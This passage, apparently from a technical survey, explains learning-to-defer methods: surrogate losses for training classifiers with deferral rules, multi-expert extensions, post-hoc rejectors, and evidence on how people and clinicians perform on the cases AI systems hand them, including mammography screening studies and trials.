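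Other systems choose a model from the question alone. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 such methods on five benchmarks. The best was 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a hypothetical system that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. No real system can match that standard, because it requires knowing in advance which models will be right. But the paper also found that the methods mostly learned which models are strong in general. On a benchmark with nine models, the 14 percent of questions that at most three models answered correctly accounted for 65 percent of the gap. Estimating each model's accuracy on the particular question would matter most for these questions.

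Language models also make poor deferral decisions when they have to weigh the costs themselves. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) told seven open models how accurate an expert was and how many points a consultation would cost. The stated accuracy was the same for every question, so the best policy was Chow's rule. For example, if the expert is right 80 percent of the time and consulting costs 0.1 points, a model should consult when its confidence is below 70 percent. At the highest cost, a correct answer from the expert earned less than a wrong answer from the model, but the models still consulted on 21 to 94 percent of questions. When consulting was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased the consultation rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes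 ranged from a 4.3-point decrease to a 5.6-point increase.

In a separate test with a real expert model, You and colleagues used the expected-cost comparison to decide when to defer, instead of leaving that decision to the eight models tested. This raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question, with a right answer worth 1 point. Replacing each model's confidence on each question with its average accuracy worked just as well, so the gain came from weighing the fee correctly, not from predicting which questions each model would get wrong.

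## Training a classifier together with its deferral rule

The optimal deferral rule treats the classifier's errors as fixed, but a designer can also influence which inputs the classifier gets wrong. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate on inputs it passes to an expert, so if it can't be accurate on every input, it may do better to specialize in the ones it keeps.

Suppose the expert is always right on one kind of input, which makes up 60 percent of the total, and can only guess on the rest. The classifier can draw only one straight line between the classes, and the designer has two candidate boundaries.

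| Boundary | Error on the first kind | Error on the second kind | Error without deferral | Error if the expert decides the first kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| B | 45% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

Ordinary training produces A, which has the lower error rate on its own. But B and the expert together make no errors, and a designer who trains the classifier first and adds the rejector afterwards never finds this combination.

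Training the two together helps because the classifier is limited. A classifier that could represent any function and learn from unlimited data would name the most probable class on every input without trading accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, so specializing would not improve it. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, gave the first theoretical analysis of how much specialization helps.

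The best classifier and rejector are the pair that minimizes the number of errors the whole system makes. As with a fixed rejection cost, this number is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps. Deferral adds a second difficulty, because the examples the classifier should learn depend on the rejector, and the examples the rejector should pass on depend on the classifier.

Madras and colleagues replaced the classifier's error count with a smooth loss, but this can also fail. When Mozannar and Sontag tested a version of that objective on photographs, the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training examples fell toward zero while the expert's stayed the same, so keeping every input gave a lower training loss than deferring.

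### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's own method treats "defer" as one more class. A network for K classes computes K + 1 scores and converts them into positive outputs that add up to 1, with q₁ to q_K for the classes and q_D for deferring. The system chooses the option with the largest output. On a training example whose true class is y, the surrogate loss is

−log q_y − [expert right] × log q_D,

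where the bracket is 1 if the expert classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, which falls as the output for the true class rises. The second term does the same for the "defer" output, but only on examples that the expert got right.

Let a be the probability that the expert is right on input x. The expected loss on x is then

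−Σₖ P(k | x) log qₖ − a log q_D.

The posteriors add up to 1, so the weights on the logarithms add up to 1 + a. Dividing the weights by this total turns them into probabilities, and the expected loss is lowest when the outputs equal those probabilities:

qₖ = P(k | x) / (1 + a) and q_D = a / (1 + a).

Suppose the two classes have posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The outputs that minimize the expected surrogate loss are 0.6/1.8, 0.4/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or 1/3, 2/9 and 4/9. The deferral output is the largest, so the system defers. Since all the outputs have the same denominator, the system always defers when the expert's accuracy is above the top posterior, which is the optimal rule when deferring carries no fee. The surrogate loss is therefore Bayes-consistent. The designer can also recover the expert's accuracy by dividing the deferral output, q_D, by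 1 − q_D. Here that gives (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8.

A more general version handles a consultation fee. On each example, it weights each option by the highest cost among all the options minus that option's own cost. With a fee of 0.1, the expected costs in the example are 0.4 and 0.6 for the two classes and 0.3 for deferring. The average weights are 0.62, 0.42 and 0.72, so deferring still has the largest output.

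Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was perfect on the first k classes and guessed on the rest. They compared the method with two separately trained networks, one to classify and one to predict whether the expert would be right. That system deferred to the expert when the second network was more confident than the first. Joint training was 1.0 percentage point more accurate on average across the values of k. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, it was 70.1 percent accurate, compared with 62.3 percent for the separate networks. Mozannar and Sontag attribute this larger gap to having one network to train instead of two.

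In another test, they simulated an average human annotator from labels that about 50 people had given to each photograph. They had these labels for only 5,000 training images, so they trained a model to predict where the annotator would err on the other 50,000. The jointly trained system was 96.3 percent accurate and deferred 48 percent of the images. The separately trained system was 95.1 percent accurate and deferred 21 percent. The annotator alone was 95.2 percent accurate, so the separately trained system saved about four fifths of the annotator's work with almost no loss of accuracy. The jointly trained system was about one point more accurate but needed the annotator for more than twice as many images.

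The systems were accurate but unfair. Mozannar and Sontag tested them on detecting hate speech in tweets, with a simulated expert who was right 90 percent of the time on both African-American English and other English. They compared the share of harmless tweets that were flagged in each group. The gap between the groups was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert, but 0.45 for the separately trained combination of the two. Joint training did not significantly reduce the combination's gap.

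The extra-class loss also doesn't reliably make a classifier specialize. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 artificial problems with two groups of inputs and restricted the system to linear functions. The expert classified one of the groups as well as possible. Training with the unmodified loss did no better than separate training. When they removed the class term on examples the expert got right, the system became 6.4 points more accurate than separate training and matched a system that was given each input's group. The altered loss is no longer Bayes-consistent, so in these problems the gain in accuracy required giving up that guarantee.

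### Estimates of expert accuracy above 1

If an expert is always right, the best "defer" output is 1/2. The network can output more than that, however, and an output of 0.6 implies an expert accuracy of 0.6/0.4, or 150 percent. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75 percent of the time on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and 20 percent of the time on the other five. The recovered accuracy was above 100 percent on 39.4 percent of the test images.

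Such a system can still defer the right inputs, but a designer needs a usable probability to weigh the expert's errors against a fee or to know how risky a deferred decision is. Capping the estimates at 1 left a calibration error of 0.076, because many images then had an estimated risk of zero. Using the "defer" output as the estimate gave calibration errors above 0.30.

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is one-versus-all training, which replaces the shared outputs with separate ones. Each class has an output that estimates the probability that the input belongs to it, and one more output estimates the probability that the expert will be right. Each output has its own logistic loss and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the example, the best outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The method is also Bayes-consistent, and it reduced the calibration error to 0.030. Its drawback is that the class outputs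 may not add up to 1 if the network is not fully optimized.

They also tested both methods on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The simulated expert was a second network that also received information about the patient and was 74 percent accurate. The distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and true errors was 8.0 with one-versus-all training and 26.7 with the extra-class method. One-versus-all training was at least as accurate overall as the extra-class method in their tests on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech.

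### Too many experts in one list

A designer with several experts can add a "defer" class for each. The best outputs then have the denominator 1 + a₁ + a₂ + …, with one term per expert. With ten experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, the outputs in the example shrink to 0.067 and 0.044 for the classes and 0.089 for each expert. The order is still correct, but the gap between the best class and the best expert falls from 0.11 to 0.02, so a small error in the outputs can reverse the decision.

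*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) showed that the experts also distort training. The loss contains one logarithm for the true class and one for each expert who is right. An example that eight experts all get right therefore counts nine times as much as one they all get wrong, even though the classifier is needed most when the experts are wrong.

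Their decoupled surrogate separates the two kinds of output. The class outputs add up to 1, as in an ordinary classifier, and each expert has an independent output between 0 and 1. The loss is

cross-entropy of the classes + λ × average logistic loss over the experts,

where λ sets how much the expert outputs count. The best outputs in the example are again 0.6 and 0.4 for the classes and 0.8 for each expert. Because the expert losses are averaged, adding exact copies of the same experts with matching outputs leaves the loss unchanged.

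Montreuil and colleagues trained systems on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who largely duplicated one another. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra classes | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |

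With 32 experts, the classifier in the extra-class system would have been 87.2 percent accurate if it had answered every input itself, so deferral reduced the system's accuracy by 16 points. The decoupled system avoided this loss, but it was only about one point more accurate than a classifier that never deferred.

The decoupled system's advantage over the extra-class system was smaller with real annotators and a fixed, pretrained image network. The decoupled system was 96.2 percent accurate with 5, 10 or 20 annotators, compared with about 95.6 percent for the extra-class system. In predicting forest types from map data, the decoupled system reached 93.4 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier trained alone. But its own classifier would have reached 94.1 percent without deferring, so deferral lowered even this system's accuracy.

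An earlier remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score on each example. Training then pushes down the scores of all the other correct experts. A specialist whose score starts slightly below a generalist's can keep falling further behind on inputs they both classify correctly. In an artificial test of this problem, PiCCE never chose a rare specialist on such inputs, while the decoupled system chose the specialist with probability 0.994.

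The decoupled surrogate improves the probability estimates without making the classifier specialize. Its class term is the ordinary training loss and doesn't depend on the expert. If the classifier and the expert outputs use separate networks, training would therefore produce boundary A in the opening example. The same is true of one-versus-all training.

### What consistency leaves out

Bayes-consistency assumes an unrestricted choice of functions, so Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, tested classifiers and rejectors that had to be linear. They generated data on which some linear classifier and linear rejector, together with the expert, make no errors. The system trained with the extra-class loss was 89.1 percent accurate and the one trained with the one-versus-all loss was 91.8 percent accurate, although both losses are Bayes-consistent.

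The extra-class loss fails because it trains the classifier even on examples that the system should defer. When the expert is right, the loss contains −log q_y and −log q_D, and its minimum is about 1.39, reached when each output is 1/2. Deferring with near certainty makes q_y almost zero and the loss very large, so the classifier keeps adjusting its boundary to fit examples that the expert could have handled.

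Mozannar and colleagues instead put the two outputs inside one logarithm:

−2 log(q_y + [expert right] × q_D).

If the expert is right, the loss is zero whenever q_y and q_D add up to 1, so the system can either answer correctly or defer. If the expert is wrong, only the correct class reduces the loss. This loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that minimizing it finds a perfect pair if one exists among the permitted functions. This holds for linear functions and common neural networks. On the data with a perfect linear pair, the system was 97.9 percent accurate.

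Realizable consistency and Bayes-consistency are independent properties. The objective of Madras and colleagues is realizable-consistent but not Bayes-consistent, and training with it gave 99.2 percent accuracy in the same test. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, where no perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule was available, it gave only 55 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for the new loss.

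Even a realizable-consistent loss may be hard to minimize. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier and linear deferral rule with a combined error rate even slightly below 50 percent, even when a perfect pair exists. NP = RP would mean that randomized algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds a perfect linear classifier if one exists.

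The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". The system then answers "positive" only if the rejector keeps the input and the classifier labels it positive. If both boundaries are straight, the inputs that get a "positive" answer form the overlap of two half-spaces (a half-space is the part of the space on one side of a boundary). Finding a good classifier and rejector is therefore as hard as learning such an overlap from examples, which Khot and Saket proved hard in 2011.

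This result concerns the worst case, and designers can still solve moderately sized problems exactly. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as an integer program. For each training example, one yes-or-no variable records whether the classifier errs and another records whether the rejector defers. Additional constraints can cap the number of deferrals or equalize error rates between groups. With 1,000 noisy training examples, the integer program reached a test error of 11.2 percent, compared with 17.8 percent for their new surrogate loss and 21.4 percent for the best earlier method. The lowest achievable error was 7.5 percent. The integer program becomes too slow on large data sets.

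### Losses with both guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, answered the question by rewriting the system loss. Let c now be the cost of deferring a particular example, between 0 and 1. The loss equals

c × [decision is not the true class] + (1 − c) × [decision is neither the true class nor "defer"].

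A wrong class costs c + (1 − c), or 1. Deferring costs c, and the true class costs nothing. They then replaced the two brackets with a decreasing function Ψ of the outputs:

c Ψ(q_y) + (1 − c) Ψ(q_y + q_D).

If Ψ is the negative logarithm and c is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise, this equals Mozannar and colleagues' loss except for the factor of 2. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it has both kinds of consistency when the cost of deferring is the expert's classification error.

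However, their setup treats the expert's answer as a fixed function of the input. An expert who has additional information may answer differently on inputs that look identical to the classifier, and the logarithmic loss can then lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the posteriors are 0.6 and 0.4 and the expert is right 65 percent of the time, whichever class is true. The loss is lowest when the system outputs about 0.45 and 0.26 for the two classes and 0.29 for deferring. The system therefore predicts the first class, although the expert is more likely to be right.

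Choosing Ψ(u) = 1 − u avoids this problem. If a is again the expert's probability of being right, the expected loss is

1 − Σₖ P(k | x) qₖ − a q_D,

which is lowest when the whole output goes to the largest of the posteriors and a. Here that is "defer". Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that this linear loss has both kinds of consistency for any cost function.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the linear loss and its guarantees to several experts. Ψ can no longer be a logarithm, because the weight on Ψ(q_y) in their formula becomes negative when two or more experts are right. With a logarithm, the loss could then fall without limit as the output for the true class approached zero.

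The linear loss corrects a network only weakly when the network is confidently wrong. If q_y and the outputs of the correct experts add up to S, the total push toward these options is S(1 − S), which is at most 1/4 and almost vanishes when S is near zero. In tests by Montreuil and colleagues, the classifier trained with this loss was right on only about 10 percent of CIFAR-10 images, no better than guessing among ten classes. On the forest data, the system deferred everything. The loss's guarantees describe its minimum, which training didn't reach.

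### Adding a rejector to a finished classifier

Designers often have a trained classifier that is impractical to retrain. They can keep it fixed and train only the rejector, an approach called post-hoc or two-stage training. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) describes this setting as crucial for many applications.

With one expert and no fee, the rejector's task is an ordinary two-class problem. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that the deferral decision makes no difference on examples that the classifier and the expert both get right or both get wrong. The rejector only has to learn which of them is right on the remaining examples. If both are right on 8,500 of 10,000 examples and both are wrong on 500, only 1,000 examples contain information about when to defer. This is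 one reason a large data set can be too small to train a good rejector.

Jitkrittum and colleagues instead use a numerical target, which is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is right and 0 otherwise. The average target at an input is the expert's accuracy minus the classifier's, so the designer can compare an estimate of this average directly with the consultation fee. If the expert's performance is hard to predict from the available information, the estimate may depend on little more than the classifier's confidence.

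*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* extends density-ratio rejection to deferral by using two idealized distributions, one for the classifier and one for the expert. It forms each distribution by weighting the training examples by exp(−loss/γ), where γ is a chosen constant, and trains a scorer to tell the two apart. With γ = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. If the classifier is right 60 percent of the time on an input and the expert 80 percent, their average weights are about 0.65 and 0.83. The classifier's share of the total is 0.44, so a threshold of 0.5 sends the input to the expert. Changing the threshold changes the deferral rate without retraining.

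The paper compares post-hoc methods on photographs and medical images, with a larger network as the expert. The methods performed similarly on clean data. When the training data had wrong labels or few examples of some classes, or when the expert was a specialist, the density-ratio method was usually the best or second best. A threshold on the classifier's confidence did extremely badly on skin images with a specialist expert. The numerical target did better than the density-ratio method on those images, but failed on tissue images with a specialist expert.

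Mozannar and colleagues compared joint and post-hoc training. In this table, "one logarithm" is their own joint loss plus an adjustable share of ordinary classifier training. "Compared confidence" means training one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert is right. "Confidence threshold" does not use the expert's accuracy to choose which inputs to defer.

| Task | Joint: one logarithm | Joint: extra class | Post-hoc: compared confidence | Post-hoc: confidence threshold |
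|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, perfect linear pair | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Artificial data with noise | 87.9% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 79.5% | 78.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human annotators | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Criminal reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.0% | 66.8% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.5% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
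| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

Joint training is clearly better in the first three rows, where the models are linear or small and the simulated experts have sharply defined strengths. In the nine tests with human decisions, five of which appear in the table, the one-logarithm loss ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.2 points better than comparing confidence. The simple confidence threshold was the best method in four of the nine. Mozannar and colleagues also tuned an additional setting for their joint loss on validation data, which may account for some of its small advantages. They recommend starting with comparing confidence and using their joint loss when model size is limited.

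According to Montreuil and colleagues, Narasimhan and colleagues found in 2022 that joint training can also leave the classifier undertrained, even with one expert, and proposed a correction to apply after training.

The decoupled surrogate lets researchers separate the effect of joint training from the effect of sharing a network. Montreuil and colleagues tested this on images of clothing. With separate networks for the classifier and the experts, training them together rather than one after the other changed the average accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A shared network trained in one stage reached about 95.9 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for separate networks. Joint training helped slightly here because the two tasks could use the same features.

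A specialized classifier is also more dependent on its expert. In the opening example, boundary B gives a perfect system while the expert handles the first kind of input, but if the expert becomes unavailable, the classifier misclassifies 45 percent of those inputs, compared with 20 percent for A. The adjustable share of ordinary training that Mozannar and colleagues include reduces this risk because the classifier also learns from deferred examples, but the loss is then no longer realizable-consistent. With post-hoc training, the designer can replace the expert by training a new rejector without changing the classifier. With either approach, adapting to a new expert requires that expert's decisions on labeled examples, and Charusaie and colleagues designed methods that choose which examples to show the expert so that fewer are needed.

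## How people perform on the cases they are handed

The optimal deferral rule compares the classifier's probability of error with the expert's. Designers usually estimate the expert's probability of error from past decisions, which people made when they handled every case themselves. They then assume that people will do equally well on the same cases when a system defers them. This assumption can fail for several reasons:

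- The system keeps the easy cases, so people's accuracy on all past cases may be higher than their accuracy on the deferred ones.
- The share of positive cases, such as patients with the disease, may change.
- People may see the classifier's prediction, or infer something from the fact that it deferred.
- People's attention or skill may change when they no longer handle ordinary cases.
- Past records may show the right answer for only some decisions, so the estimate may be wrong from the start.

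### Harder cases and a different mix

Suppose a clerk misreads 1 percent of clear characters and 20 percent of smudged ones, and one character in 20 is smudged. The clerk's overall error rate is just under 2 percent, but if a machine defers only the smudged characters to the clerk, the clerk will misread 20 percent of them.

Radiologists and AI systems seem to find many of the same mammograms difficult. The radiology society RSNA describes a proposed screening method in which the AI decides alone when it is certain and sends the other exams to two radiologists. Sarah Verboom, who led the research, said that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). The method still reduced the radiologists' workload by 38 percent without changing the number of cancers found.

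Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the task of deciding whether an animal is present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. In past data, individual volunteers were right 96.1 percent of the time and the model 97.2 percent. The researchers used these data to find the range of model scores in which people were more likely to be right than the model, and set the system to defer about 1 percent of images. They then showed 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online, who were right only 58.4 percent of the time when given no information about the model.

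The two human figures are not directly comparable, because the online participants had only brief training and the model had misclassified half of the 80 images, compared with 42 percent of all deferred images. Adjusting for this difference in error rates gives the participants an accuracy of roughly 60 percent, while the model's is 57.7 percent. Deferring to these participants would produce only about two more correct classifications per hundred deferred images, or two per 10,000 images overall.

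The cases a system defers can also be easier for people than the average case. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. Their system used the method of Raghu and colleagues to choose which photographs to defer. People who labeled randomly selected photographs were right 67.1 percent of the time. People who labeled only deferred photographs, without knowing they had been deferred, were right 83.7 percent of the time. The AI would have been right on 60 percent of those deferred photographs.

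The published accuracies imply that the system deferred about 17 percent of the photographs. Together, the AI and the people who knew about the deferral were 80.0 percent accurate, compared with 75.8 percent for the AI alone. Deferral worked much better here than in the Serengeti study, probably because people and the AI found different photographs hard and the system could predict which ones suited people. In a related experiment, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, found that joint performance improved when the AI chose cases to hand to people, but not when people chose cases to hand to the AI.

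Deferral can also change the share of positive cases that people see. Suppose a radiologist detects 80 percent of cancers and wrongly recalls 2 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women have cancer, the radiologist's error rate is 2.2 percent. If the system handles most of the healthy women's mammograms itself, and 10 percent of the women it refers to the radiologist have cancer, the error rate rises to 3.8 percent, even though the radiologist reads each mammogram as before.

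The radiologist should, however, read them somewhat differently than before. Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. A woman with this shadow has a 17 percent chance of having cancer when 1 percent of the women have the disease, but a 69 percent chance when 10 percent do. A radiologist who doesn't know that the mix has changed may dismiss shadows that now warrant a biopsy.

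### What people know about the model's view

Bondi and colleagues also tested whether what people are told about the model affects their accuracy. Each participant saw some images with no message, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction and some with both. The table gives the participants' accuracy, with the bottom row derived from the published averages.

| | Not told about the deferral | Told about the deferral |
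|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

Participants were more accurate when they knew the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that they expected the deferred images to be difficult and concentrated harder. Seeing the model's prediction reduced accuracy, because it misled participants more often than it helped them. When the prediction was right, showing it alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with no message. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9 percent, which is worse than guessing.

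This asymmetry arose because people and the model tended to make the same mistakes. Without any message, participants already agreed with the model on 69.6 percent of the images it classified correctly, so seeing a correct prediction could change few answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9 percent of the images it misclassified, so seeing a wrong prediction could change more. Participants were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure, as people often are on deferred cases.

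In the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, telling people about the deferral did not significantly affect their accuracy, which was 84.5 percent for those who knew and 83.7 percent for those who didn't. Both groups were more confident in their ability than people who labeled random photographs, apparently because the deferred photographs suited them. Bondi and colleagues did not expect their results to hold for other data sets or for people with more expertise. Together, the two studies suggest that designers have to test each message on the people who will use the system.

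The largest recent experiment is in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), where 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients based on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment. An AI model gave a separate score for each condition.

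Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to be harmful. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones, about 11 percent of those withheld, because a real system would not be perfect. The experiment therefore measured how clinicians respond to deferral and did not test how well a system chooses what to defer.

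The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the additional unneeded treatments but none of the additional missed ones. The difference in overall accuracy between 62 and 55 percent was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 percent was. Relying on the 31 percent measured without AI could therefore lead a designer to make the wrong choice. If a classifier missed 36 percent of the conditions that needed treatment, deferring them would appear to reduce missed treatments but would actually increase them.

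Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily, in which case the problem might not arise when a system defers the whole patient.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small for a formal comparison. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the difference from the baseline. The order does not affect the comparison between the two randomized groups, which missed almost the same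 share of needed treatments.

### Attention and skill over time

Each of these experiments took participants about half an hour or less, so none could show how people's skill changes over time. The extra concentration on deferred images might fade after a few weeks. People might also get better at difficult cases by seeing more of them, or worse because they no longer see enough ordinary ones for comparison.

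Deferral can drastically reduce how much practice people get. For the Serengeti cameras, Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The designer would soon have no recent data on how people handle the other 99 percent. If the classifier later got worse at those images, the designer would have only old records for judging whether people would do better. Occasionally giving people images that the classifier would normally handle would provide new data and some practice, but it would take a little more of their time.

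### Simulations with past mammogram readings

Most medical studies of deferral are simulations. Researchers run the AI on old cases with known outcomes and use the doctor's original decision wherever the system would have deferred.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, analyzed a system in which an algorithm decides the cases it is certain about and refers the other mammograms to a radiologist. According to the trade publication Hospital Healthcare, the combination detected 89.7 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 93.8 percent of healthy women, while automating 60.7 percent of the readings. Both rates were higher than the radiologists' own.

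The analysis uses the decisions that radiologists made on the referred mammograms during ordinary screening, when they also read the easy mammograms and no algorithm flagged the uncertain ones. The result therefore shows what the system would achieve if removing the easy mammograms and flagging the uncertain ones did not change how radiologists read.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed CoDoC, a system that can be added to a finished diagnostic AI. It decides whether to defer to clinicians using only the AI's confidence score. From past cases, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. The designer chooses how much weight to give each group, and CoDoC defers at the scores where the clinicians' weighted accuracy is higher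 than the AI's. It smooths these estimates because cases with the disease are rare. In the British data, only 243 of the 12,169 cases used to fit the rule had cancer, so an unsmoothed rule could easily reflect chance.

The British test used mammograms from 25,856 women. In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further opinion can settle disagreements. This process detected 67.6 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 96.1 percent of healthy women. CoDoC detected 71.0 percent and cleared 95.1 percent when set to find more cancers, and detected 68.3 percent and cleared 96.9 percent when set to raise fewer false alarms. The second setting reduced the radiologists' workload by 66 percent. By these rounded figures, it also reduced false alarms by about a fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 25 percent.

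For each deferred mammogram, the simulation used the decision that the readers had recorded between 2012 and 2015, including any further opinion. This assumes that they would decide the same way if they read only about a third as many mammograms, with a different share of cancers, and knew that the AI had deferred them. It also assumes that the readers would influence each other as they did then, when the second reader could see the first one's opinion. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical.

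A moderate change in readers' behavior could cancel the 3.4 percentage point advantage of the setting that detects more cancers. If readers missed 11 more of every 100 cancers deferred to them, matching the rise in missed treatments in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the advantage would disappear once the system deferred about 31 percent of all cancers. The two tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but it gives an idea of how accurate the assumption has to be.

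Before changing how anyone works, a hospital can still use simulations on old records to rule out AI systems that have no chance of helping. Dvijotham and colleagues tested deferral with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays for tuberculosis. With three of the systems, deferral did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone. For the other two, they showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement.

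### Decisions whose outcomes nobody observed

These simulations also need the right answer for every past case, but the person's decision often determines whether anyone learns it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and a radiologist recalls 6 of those 10, whose cancers are then confirmed by biopsy. If nobody examines the other women, the records will contain only 6 cancers, and the radiologist will appear to have missed none.

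Long follow-up reduces this problem, because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or show up at a later screening. For the British women, Dvijotham and colleagues counted every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, and the first reader detected 62.7 percent of them. For one of their American data sets, they counted only cancers with a positive biopsy within 120 days, and the radiologists detected 96.7 percent.

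The readers and patients also differed, so follow-up may not explain the whole gap. A short follow-up period leaves out many cancers that the radiologist missed, while a long one includes some that were not yet visible. A designer who accepted the higher figure would think that radiologists almost never miss a cancer, and would defer too many cases to them.

For other decisions, waiting does not help. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases that person. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 120 reoffend, and jails the other 400. The judge made 120 mistakes (12 percent) if all 400 would have reoffended, and 520 (52 percent) if none would have. The records are consistent with any figure in between, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range. The classifier has the same problem if its training examples include only released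 defendants.

Judges may have jailed some defendants because of something the files don't show, so a designer can't safely assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar files. The most direct solution is to obtain the missing outcomes for a random sample. A bank can do this by granting some loans it would normally refuse, but a court can hardly release defendants at random.

### Evidence from screening trials

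When radiologists work with the AI in a trial, researchers do not have to assume how they will behave. The largest such trial in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

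| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support would increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. The observed rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. AI support therefore met the standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The share of cancers detected rose by a statistically significant amount. According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

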